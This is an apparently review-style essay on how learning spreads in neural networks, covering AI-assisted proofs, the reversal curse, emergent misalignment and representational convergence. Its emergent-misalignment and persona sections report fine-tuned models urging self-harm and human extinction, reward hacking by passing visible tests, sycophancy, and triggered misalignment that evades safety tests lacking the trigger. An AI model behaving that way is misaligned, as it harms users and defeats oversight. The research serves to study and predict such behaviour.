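In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped solve two of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. As Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on 20 November. The same day, Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

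The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, accepted it.

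No proof of either result existed before, so no model could have found one in its training data. This refutes the strong claim that models can solve only problems whose solutions closely resemble ones they have seen. The checkers also reject any step that doesn't follow, so a string of familiar-looking steps would not have been enough.

One can still make the weaker claim that each step resembles something in the training data and only the combination is new. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio describes the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so "recombining known ideas" may describe nearly all mathematics. To make the claim more specific, someone would have to measure how far the new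 steps are from the training data, and no such measurement accompanied the proofs. Alpöge published no readable version, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. It will take time to find out which of the ideas are new.

The proof also involved human guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier area of mathematics, then steered the work towards one where he thought he could combine two ideas. He says that a key idea near the end of the proof came from Claude. Human guidance isn't always so extensive. The *Quanta* report contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

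A finished proof is weak evidence of how accuracy changes with distance from the training examples, because it leaves out the failed attempts. If a model gets an unfamiliar step right only once in 1,000 attempts, but a checker rejects the other 999, the final proof is still correct. Without any checking, even a model that gets 99% of its steps right has only about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. A model whose accuracy falls steeply with distance can therefore still produce a very long correct proof if a checker rejects its errors. Such a system can also meet Rocha and colleagues' criterion, which allows a neural network to suggest candidates as long as something exact produces the final result.

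### Models that stop at a date

A cleaner test would use models trained only on text written before a chosen date, and give them problems that people solved later. Some programming benchmarks already use problems published after a model's training cutoff. Voigt and colleagues point out that this rules out copying the answer, but researchers still can't tell how far the new problems are from those in the training data, which are usually secret.

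If the training set were open, researchers could search it for the closest earlier work. They could also train several models with different cut-off dates and give them the same problem. For example, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. By 1986, other mathematicians had shown that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, so a model with a cut-off of 1992 would start much closer to the proof than one with a cut-off of 1980. As in the CLIP deletion experiments, the test item would stay the same while its distance from the training data changed.

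Later knowledge can leak into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. An earlier cut-off also leaves less text to train on, so the 1980 model might fail because it is weaker in general. Training every model on the same amount of text would help separate this effect from that of distance.

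## How far a trained behaviour spreads in a language model

Researchers measure how far a learned response spreads by fine-tuning a model on one fact or habit and then testing for it in other contexts, which again gives a transfer curve. Two well-known results seem to contradict the idea that learning carries over to similar cases and fades with distance. In one, a model trained on one sentence fails on another that means almost the same thing. In the other, training a model on computer code changes how it answers people who say they are bored.

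### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Half of the facts put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and half put the description first. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact was worded in 30 ways. The researchers then tested the model on the facts with new prompts, in both orders.

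| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model's accuracy was zero, and its probabilities showed no sign of partial learning either. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra facts shown in both orders did not help.

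GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. Berglund and colleagues asked it to name a parent of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they took the pairs it had got right and asked for the parent's child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

A model that reversed every sentence would often be wrong. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For instance, every spaniel is a dog, but not every dog is a spaniel. The reversal is valid in the celebrity experiment because each description fits only one person.

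The likely cause is the training objective. Predicting the next token of "A is B" teaches the model to produce B after A, but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training on facts in only one direction leaves the weights that would store the reversed facts at zero.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence. Accuracy on reversed facts ("B is A" after training on "A is B") rose to between 17% and 100%, depending on the method and dataset. When the blank never covered A during training, accuracy fell back to 0%. Even in the successful models, a fact and its reversal had very different representations, and Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the models store them as two separate entries.

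The reversal curse also depends on how the model receives the facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After fine-tuning, the model again got almost no reversals right, but it was nearly perfect when the whole training set was in its prompt. They then gave a model the facts in its prompt, had it write out reversals and other inferences, and added these texts to the fine-tuning data. With this addition, fine-tuning was about as accurate as prompting.

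Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception when they fine-tuned the model on short articles about a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for names. The model answered some reversed questions better than chance, even without added inferences in the training data. Other facts in the articles may have given it another way to infer the answer. For example, a model that has read that birds include eagles can also infer that eagles are birds from a sentence about eagles having wings.

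The reversal curse is consistent with Shepard's law, which concerns how far the *same* response carries over to new inputs. GPT-3 learned to respond to a description with a name, and it did so for 96.7% of new prompts, which is strong transfer to nearby inputs. The reversed question requires a different response, so failure on it is not evidence against the law. The curse does refute the looser assumption that learning spreads to everything with the same meaning.

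In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) report a closer equivalent of a gradient. They had a small model memorise pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, then trained it on an ordinary question, such as who someone's mother is, for half of the pairs. For the other half, the probability of the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.79 with the same question and from 0 to 0.17 with reworded ones. Across languages, the probability was highest in English, the language of the training question, followed by Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese. This order fits a decline with distance, but five ranked languages are too few to show the shape of that decline, and the model may simply handle some languages better than others.

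### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

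According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Code presented as educational is still insecure, so resemblance between the code and the later questions can't be the whole explanation.

Rates of misalignment after fine-tuning on bad advice vary widely. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to between 28% and 67% of general questions, depending on the instructions at the start of the prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) measured a rate of 4.5% in an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice.

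Some of this variation comes from the tests. Domingues and colleagues note that most studies use no more than about fifty questions, and that the measured rate of misalignment changes with the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). They left out items on the subject of the training data. Models with nearly equal overall rates often misbehaved in quite different ways. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone doesn't cause the effect.

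*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately.

Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training spreads so far. One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many characters from their training text, and that harmful examples strengthen a bad one. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity that makes a normal model misaligned when researchers increase it. The pattern is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI adds that some other patterns become less active, and that restoring their activity can realign the model. Other researchers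 attribute the spread to the intentions that the training data imply, or to the training process itself.

### Does misalignment fade with distance?

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest near the training data. They tested 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset on 822 user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they took each question's representation at its last token in a middle layer and computed its cosine distance from the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another language model scored each answer for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

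They sorted the questions by distance and averaged evilness over groups of up to 20 questions. Evilness fell as distance increased in all 12 cases, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

Averaging questions in groups makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single questions, and Li and colleagues showed the best layer for each case. A lucky choice of layer can't account for the result, though, because with about 42 groups, the best of 60 unrelated layers would typically reach a correlation of only about −0.36 by chance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) also predicted the scores of individual questions from representations computed before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variance.

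Like He and Su's correlations, Li and colleagues' result shows a decline but not its shape. The decline may also have another cause in the three datasets of bad advice (medical, financial and sporting). There, the questions nearest the training data tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended questions leave the most room for a harmful answer. Insecure code showed no such pattern, so the decline there needs a different explanation.

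The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. With Euclidean distance, it changed sign for a Gemma model trained on insecure code. The model's representations pointed in nearly the same direction but differed greatly in length, so Euclidean distance mostly measured differences in length.

Distance also poorly predicted the effects of small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to the end of a question changed the evilness of the answers a great deal, with average spreads of 52 to 74 points, but the correlation with distance was only −0.06 to −0.12. For paraphrases, it ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. Li and colleagues got stronger correlations with evilness, between 0.33 and 0.75, by using a direction in the space that they had fitted to the evilness scores of the 822 original questions.

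They also reject the persona explanation. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the evilness of the answers did not vary consistently with distance from the insecure code. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model adopt an evil character in every context. But an instruction in the prompt applies to every question, and these models had never trained on the insecure code, so there was little reason to expect the instruction's effect to fade with distance from it. Fine-tuning could still strengthen a bad character mainly in contexts that resemble the training data.

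Some behaviours also fade more than others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, then tested them in others. They converted the rate of such answers in each subject to a *probit* scale, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. When the converted rates for any two subjects were plotted against each other, the points from all models and training settings fell close to a single straight line, much like the lines Miller and colleagues found for accuracy.

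If the line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of questions in the training subject should give them to 31% in the other subject, and a model at 98% should reach 50%. When Mukherjee and colleagues used such lines to predict a model they had left out, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy.

Sycophancy was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject, but unsafe answers usually increased more slowly in new subjects. A single curve relating a behaviour's spread to the distance between subjects, such as medicine and sport, can't describe both behaviours unless its steepness can vary.

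### The Persona Hierarchy Model

A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that comes before the user's question. Zhao and colleagues recount that OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for using creature metaphors under a "nerdy" system prompt, and the chatbot began mentioning goblins in conversations where they didn't belong. The researchers wanted to know why some behaviours spread beyond the prompt used in training while others remain limited to it.

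One hypothesis is that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona influences all its other roles. If so, training that changes the default should have widespread effects, while training that changes only a more distant role should have local ones.

To test this, they trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and *reward hacking* (here, writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). They trained each model on each behaviour separately under 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to an instruction to play an echo of extinct societies.

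Before fine-tuning, they placed each system prompt s in front of 10,000 web texts and averaged the representations at the last input token. If μ(s) is this average at a given layer and μ(0) is the average with the default prompt, the distance is

d(s) = 1 − cos(μ(s), μ(0)), averaged over a band of middle layers.

*Narrowness* here means the rate of the trained behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, so it is zero when the behaviour is equally common under all of them. In one set of runs, models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others, a narrowness of about 63 percentage points.

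The further a training prompt was from the default, the more narrowly the behaviour spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues caution that distance predicts which training prompts will give narrower spread than others, but not how far a particular behaviour will spread.

This correlation is with the training prompt's distance from a shared default, not from the test prompt, so it is not itself a generalisation gradient. An ordinary gradient could still produce it if the default lies near the middle of all the prompts, because a training prompt far from the default would then also be far from most test prompts. Separating the two explanations would require comparing training prompts at different distances from the default but the same distance from the test prompt.

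Other evidence favours a shared component. Zhao and colleagues replaced a fine-tuned model's internal activity at chosen tokens with that of the original model. Behaviours that had spread widely depended more on the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, which are the same under every system prompt, while behaviours that had stayed narrow depended more on the system prompt's tokens.

They also moved prompts closer to the default before training the behaviour. They first trained the model to answer 8,000 web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would under the default prompt, then trained the behaviour under the playful mentor prompt.

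| First stage | Distance from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful prompt imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful prompt imitates "amnesiac" | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| "Echo" prompt imitates "amnesiac" | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Imitating the default broadened all three behaviours, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlations are. But the effect on goblins was modest, even though the distance had almost vanished. The control in the last row, which did not involve the playful prompt, hardly changed the distance. The narrowness of sycophancy still fell by 9 points, so some of the effect on sycophancy may come from extra training of any kind.

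An earlier round of ordinary training under the default prompt had a similar effect. Goblin training under other prompts normally left the rate elsewhere at 0.4%. When a first round under the default prompt had already raised that rate to 46.4%, the same training raised it to 68.0%.

### Facts that support new learning

A model's existing knowledge also affects where a new fact spreads. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models already know, such as the continent of each place, and gave every answer a random new label. For example, "Europe" might become "crab" and "Asia" might become "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the labels for some places, presenting them as emblems in a novel and never mentioning continents. They then tested whether a model that had learned that Paris has the crab would also give the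 crab to Munich, which was not in the training data.

They predicted the answer from the model's representations before fine-tuning. For each relation, they reduced the representations of places (or other subjects) to 16 coordinates with equal variance and trained a linear classifier to predict the original answer. They measured how *linearly readable* the relation was by taking the classifier's accuracy on held-out subjects and subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

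Across 70 relations, this measure correlated with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new subjects at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. The correlation remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the original facts, the numbers of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects occurred in ordinary text. Recall alone had a correlation of only 0.63 to 0.74. A model may therefore be able to state a fact reliably without being able to use it to generalise.

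Some correlation is expected, because the classifier and the fine-tuned model both have to extend labels from some subjects to others. The fine-tuned model could instead have derived the label from the fact that Munich is in Europe, but its errors suggest that it mostly didn't. Its wrong answer was among the classifier's top three answers in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. It was among the original model's top three in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

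A property can be linearly readable from a model's representations even when the examples that share it aren't close together. Paris may be closer to Tokyo than to a Bavarian village in the space as a whole, since both are capitals, but one direction can still separate Europe from Asia. Training on many places can give that direction more weight, as it does in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' kernel machine. The crab label then spreads across Europe and largely stops at its border, like the hidden property in Shepard's account of natural kinds.

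### Can the right space save the law?

A defender of Shepard's law could say that both hard cases fit the law if distance is measured in the right space. The network may represent a fact and its reversal far apart, even though they mean the same to a reader. Insecure code and bad financial advice may be close together in a space of characters or intentions, although they look unrelated.

This reply can fit any result. Suppose a fine-tuned model misbehaves on 60% of questions like its training data and 30% of questions on another subject, so half of the behaviour carries over. The law holds if we set the distance between the subjects to 0.69, because e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.5. For the reversal curse, where nothing carries over, we can make the distance infinite. If we choose distances this way, no experiment could count against the law. Shepard limited this circularity by allowing only a few dimensions.

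The reply becomes a finding when researchers choose the space without looking at the transfer they want to explain, and then use it to predict new cases. Mehri and Schütze come closest to doing this. They fixed the number of coordinates in advance, chose the layer using only the training subjects and predicted the results for others. They confirmed that a readable boundary predicts transfer, but did not test whether transfer decays with distance.

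Li and colleagues partly meet the standard. They measured distance before fine-tuning but chose the layer afterwards. Their paraphrase test is valuable because the distance measure could have failed it, and it did fail. Claiming that paraphrases are far apart in some other space would explain the failure only if that space also predicted something else. The direction they fitted meets this requirement, since it came from one set of questions and worked on altered versions of others. It tracks increasing misbehaviour, but it does not measure distance from the training data.

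The best evidence for the persona version of the reply would be a map of characters or values made without any fine-tuning results. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) attempts something like this by using general examples of each value to predict which other values will change when a model is trained on that value. The general examples predicted these changes about as well as the real training data with one method and significantly better with another.

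The reversal curse is harder to reconcile with the similarity law. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model failed to reverse facts after fine-tuning on them, but the same model could reverse the same facts when they were in the prompt. A fixed distance between two sentences can't explain both results. Saving the law would mean restricting it to changes in the weights, where the natural measure of similarity is the tangent kernel. That kernel already gives the effect of one small training step, so predicting that effect correctly wouldn't test the law. To test it, one would have to predict the outcome of a whole fine-tuning run from a kernel computed before training.

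Even a well-chosen space would leave the law's main claim open, because none of these experiments tests whether transfer falls steeply and then flattens.

### Predicting unwanted behaviour

Developers can't test a fine-tuned model on every prompt it will receive. If they could predict from the original model where a behaviour will spread, they would know which prompts to test before releasing the fine-tuned one. An unfalsifiable law can't help with this, because it gives the distances only after the misbehaviour has appeared.

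Current predictions are rough. Li and colleagues' distances can help rank broad groups of questions by risk, but a safe answer to one question is weak evidence that the model will answer a slightly reworded version safely. Testing at a single distance can also mislead developers comparing training methods. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) tested models on programming problems at increasing distances from a training example and found that the best method at one distance was not always the best at another.

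Researchers can also limit the spread directly. Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three consecutive layers of each model. When they updated the last three layers, the model usually still learned unsafe answers in the training subject, but these spread less to other subjects than when they updated the first three. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers under the default prompt. In one coding experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) led to reward hacking in 42% to 55% of answers. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy.

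The same penalty can make a bad behaviour harder to find in safety tests that don't include its trigger. Zhao and colleagues trained models on risky financial advice with a trigger in the system prompt, such as a particular date or session number. With the penalty, the models gave misaligned answers to 2% to 5% of general questions when the trigger was absent, and to 60% to 69% when it was present.

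## Whether networks converge on the same similarity structure

Predicting where a behaviour will spread depends on distances measured inside one model. If differently trained networks arrange the same items in the same way, those distances are a reasonable guide to other networks. Otherwise, researchers have to measure them again for every model. The *representational alignment* of two systems is the degree to which they give the same items the same similarity structure. Researchers disagree about how closely networks align, partly because they measure alignment in different ways.

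### Three measures of agreement

One network may represent an item with 768 coordinates and another with 4,096, and the two sets of coordinates don't correspond. The usual measures therefore take a shared set of items and compare the relations among their representations in each network.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares two networks by listing the distance between every pair of items in each and correlating the two lists. With rank correlation, the result is unaffected by any stretching that keeps the distances in the same order.

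*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares dot products. Subtract the average representation from every item's representation, and let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of items i and j in one network and Lᵢⱼ the same in the other. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all i and j. CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale, and the largest differences among the items dominate the score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it after showing that a more permissive kind of measure can't work. If a measure ignores every invertible linear transformation and there are more coordinates than items, one set of points can generally be mapped onto any other, so the score means nothing.

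*Neighbour overlap* is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other. It doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are or how the other items are arranged. For unrelated networks and n items, its expected value is k/(n − 1).

Suppose two networks each place four items on a line. Network A has the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the car at 5 and the lorry at 7. Network B has the dog at 0, the cat at 1, the lorry at 5 and the car at 7.

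| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 |
| Car and lorry | 2 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 7 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 6 |
| Dog and lorry | 6 | 5 |
| Cat and lorry | 7 | 4 |

The measures give different scores for these two networks because they describe different kinds of agreement. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so neighbour overlap is 1 with k = 1. With k = 2 it drops to 0.5, which is below the 0.67 expected by chance. The four large distances are in reverse order, so RSA with ranks gives only 0.43. CKA gives 0.72 (for points on a line, it is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions).

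### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Each of these measures uses a similarity or distance within each network, usually cosine similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that cosine similarity can be arbitrary even when a model's predictions are completely determined.

A recommender system can learn a vector for each user and each film and predict a rating from their dot product. If two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the second coordinate of every film by 0.1 and the second coordinate of every user by 10 leaves all the predicted ratings the same, but the films are now at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Rescaling the first coordinate instead gives −0.98. Unless something in training fixes the scale of each coordinate, the data don't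 determine whether the two films' cosine similarity is high or low.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts this result but attributes it to the training objective. If the objective is suited to vectors of length one, the rescaling is no longer possible and the ambiguity disappears. Normalising the vectors to length one after ordinary dot-product training wouldn't help, because cosine similarity already ignores length. CLIP's loss compares only directions, so the objection doesn't apply to its output vectors. It can still apply to the hidden layers of most classifiers and language models, which aren't trained this way.

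### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Photographs, captions and other data are records of the same underlying world.
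2. Every additional task rules out some representations, so networks that can do many tasks have fewer to choose from.
3. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation for their tasks, and training favours simple solutions.
4. As networks grow and train on more varied data, they should therefore approach one representation, whatever kind of data they learn from.

Huh and colleagues derive the conclusion exactly for an idealised learner that distinguishes observations that occur together from random pairs, much as CLIP does. Apart from a constant, the dot product it learns for observations a and b is log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]. If dogs and leads each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, this is log(0.05/0.01) = 1.6. The value is the same for photographs and captions if each event corresponds to exactly one photograph and one caption. Real data don't meet this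 condition. They point out that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they expect the amount of information the two kinds of data share to limit alignment.

Their evidence comes mostly from neighbour overlap with k = 10. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had more similar representations. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the language models the captions and the vision models the images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

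The highest overlap was only 0.16, so on average the two models shared fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours. That is far more than the 0.01 expected by chance, but far less than a common representation would produce. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because the exact similarity between unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

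### Correcting for the size of the networks

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued that larger networks can look more alike just because they are larger.

Unrelated representations with many dimensions get a positive CKA by chance. If two such representations of 1,024 items each spread their variance evenly over 100 dimensions, their CKA averages about 0.1. With 400 dimensions, it averages about 0.4. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

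Depth can also inflate the similarity score. Researchers don't know in advance which layers should match, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For two networks with 24 layers each, that means 576 comparisons, any of which could score highly by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their images. They repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and took roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold τ. If the unshuffled score is s, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.27.

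They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same Wikipedia data. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to very short distances showed no alignment after correction, so the networks had similar sets of neighbours but did not place them at similar distances.

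Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on shared local neighbourhoods. A correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and they present their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence rather than proof against it.

### How local is "local"?

An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 aren't necessarily close to it. If the set contains only a few vehicles, a photograph of a sports car may have a bus among its nearest neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with the original set to 0.008 with 15 million items.

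They suggest this happens because, with more candidates, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same model of car. Both are good neighbours, but they don't overlap. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure still worked. When k was kept at 1% of the collection's size, overlap between vision and language models remained stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model represent broad categories similarly, but the items within them much less so.

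Short captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, which could explain the gap. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used a language model to help write longer captions for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. Even then, RSA between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the value for two good vision models. CKA reached 83% to 92%, as one would expect if the agreement lies mainly in the few broadest differences between images.

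They also tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. When they judged the newer models by reasoning and general knowledge, alignment with vision no longer increased in line with the original trend. On the older benchmarks, which are closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure of *which* items are related with global measures of *how far apart* they are. These measures differ in both scale and what they compare, so either difference could explain the result. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two differences.

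They needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. In the four-item example, both trees link the cat to the dog and the car to the lorry. The third link joins the dog to the car in network A and the cat to the lorry in network B, so the overlap is two thirds.

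Tree overlap was above chance in all of the same 204 pairs of models, after the same correction, and generally increased with model size. Tree overlap and neighbour overlap gave almost the same ranking of the pairs, with a correlation of 0.97.

They then also required the shared links to have similar lengths. They weighted each shared link by e^(−|log r|/τ), where r is the ratio of its rescaled lengths in the two networks and τ (not the threshold above) sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link's weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 and 0.39 when τ is 0.1.

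| Tolerance (τ) | Neighbour agreement remaining | Tree agreement remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this drop is inevitable, because a stricter test always lowers the score, and at τ = 0.01 even a 1% difference in length removes most of a link's weight. Agreement also rose less with model size under stricter tests, which is more telling. You et al. concluded that relations converge at both scales, while distances converge much less.

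### Whether the correction removes the signal

The October reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), disputes both the tree measure and the correction.

A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap is partly a local measure. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. In the four-item example, the trees share the two nearest-neighbour links and differ on the only link that joins the animals to the vehicles. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased with model size. The evidence for global convergence of relations is therefore weaker than the 0.97 correlation suggests. That correlation may be so high because the two measures count many of the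 same links.

They object that the correction can penalise larger models too heavily. The layers where CKA's chance level is highest tend to set the threshold, and these need not be the layers where the networks agree best. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a corrected score of 0.38. A larger model with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45 gets 0.27, so the correction reverses their order.

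Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA followed model size in four families of language models, before and after correction.

| Family | Raw CKA and model size | Corrected CKA and model size |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The corrected trend kept its sign in all four families when the comparison used fixed layers, either the middle ones or the last. The trend also stayed nearly the same after correction when measured with a version of CKA whose chance level is zero. Gröger and colleagues' method is still a sound test of whether two networks agree more than expected by chance. It is less suitable for ranking networks whose chance levels differ, which a claim about growing convergence requires.

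This doesn't establish global convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The trends also depended on clipping. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme coordinate values before measuring similarity, because a few oversized coordinates can dominate cosine similarity. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layers fell from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the finding that had held up after every earlier correction can reverse, at least in one family.

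Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, two training objectives can produce networks that agree on the order of all distances between items and differ only in how they stretch them. But in real vision and language models, allowing for such a stretch explained almost none of the disagreement left by a straight-line fit, so some items really are closer together in one network than in the other.

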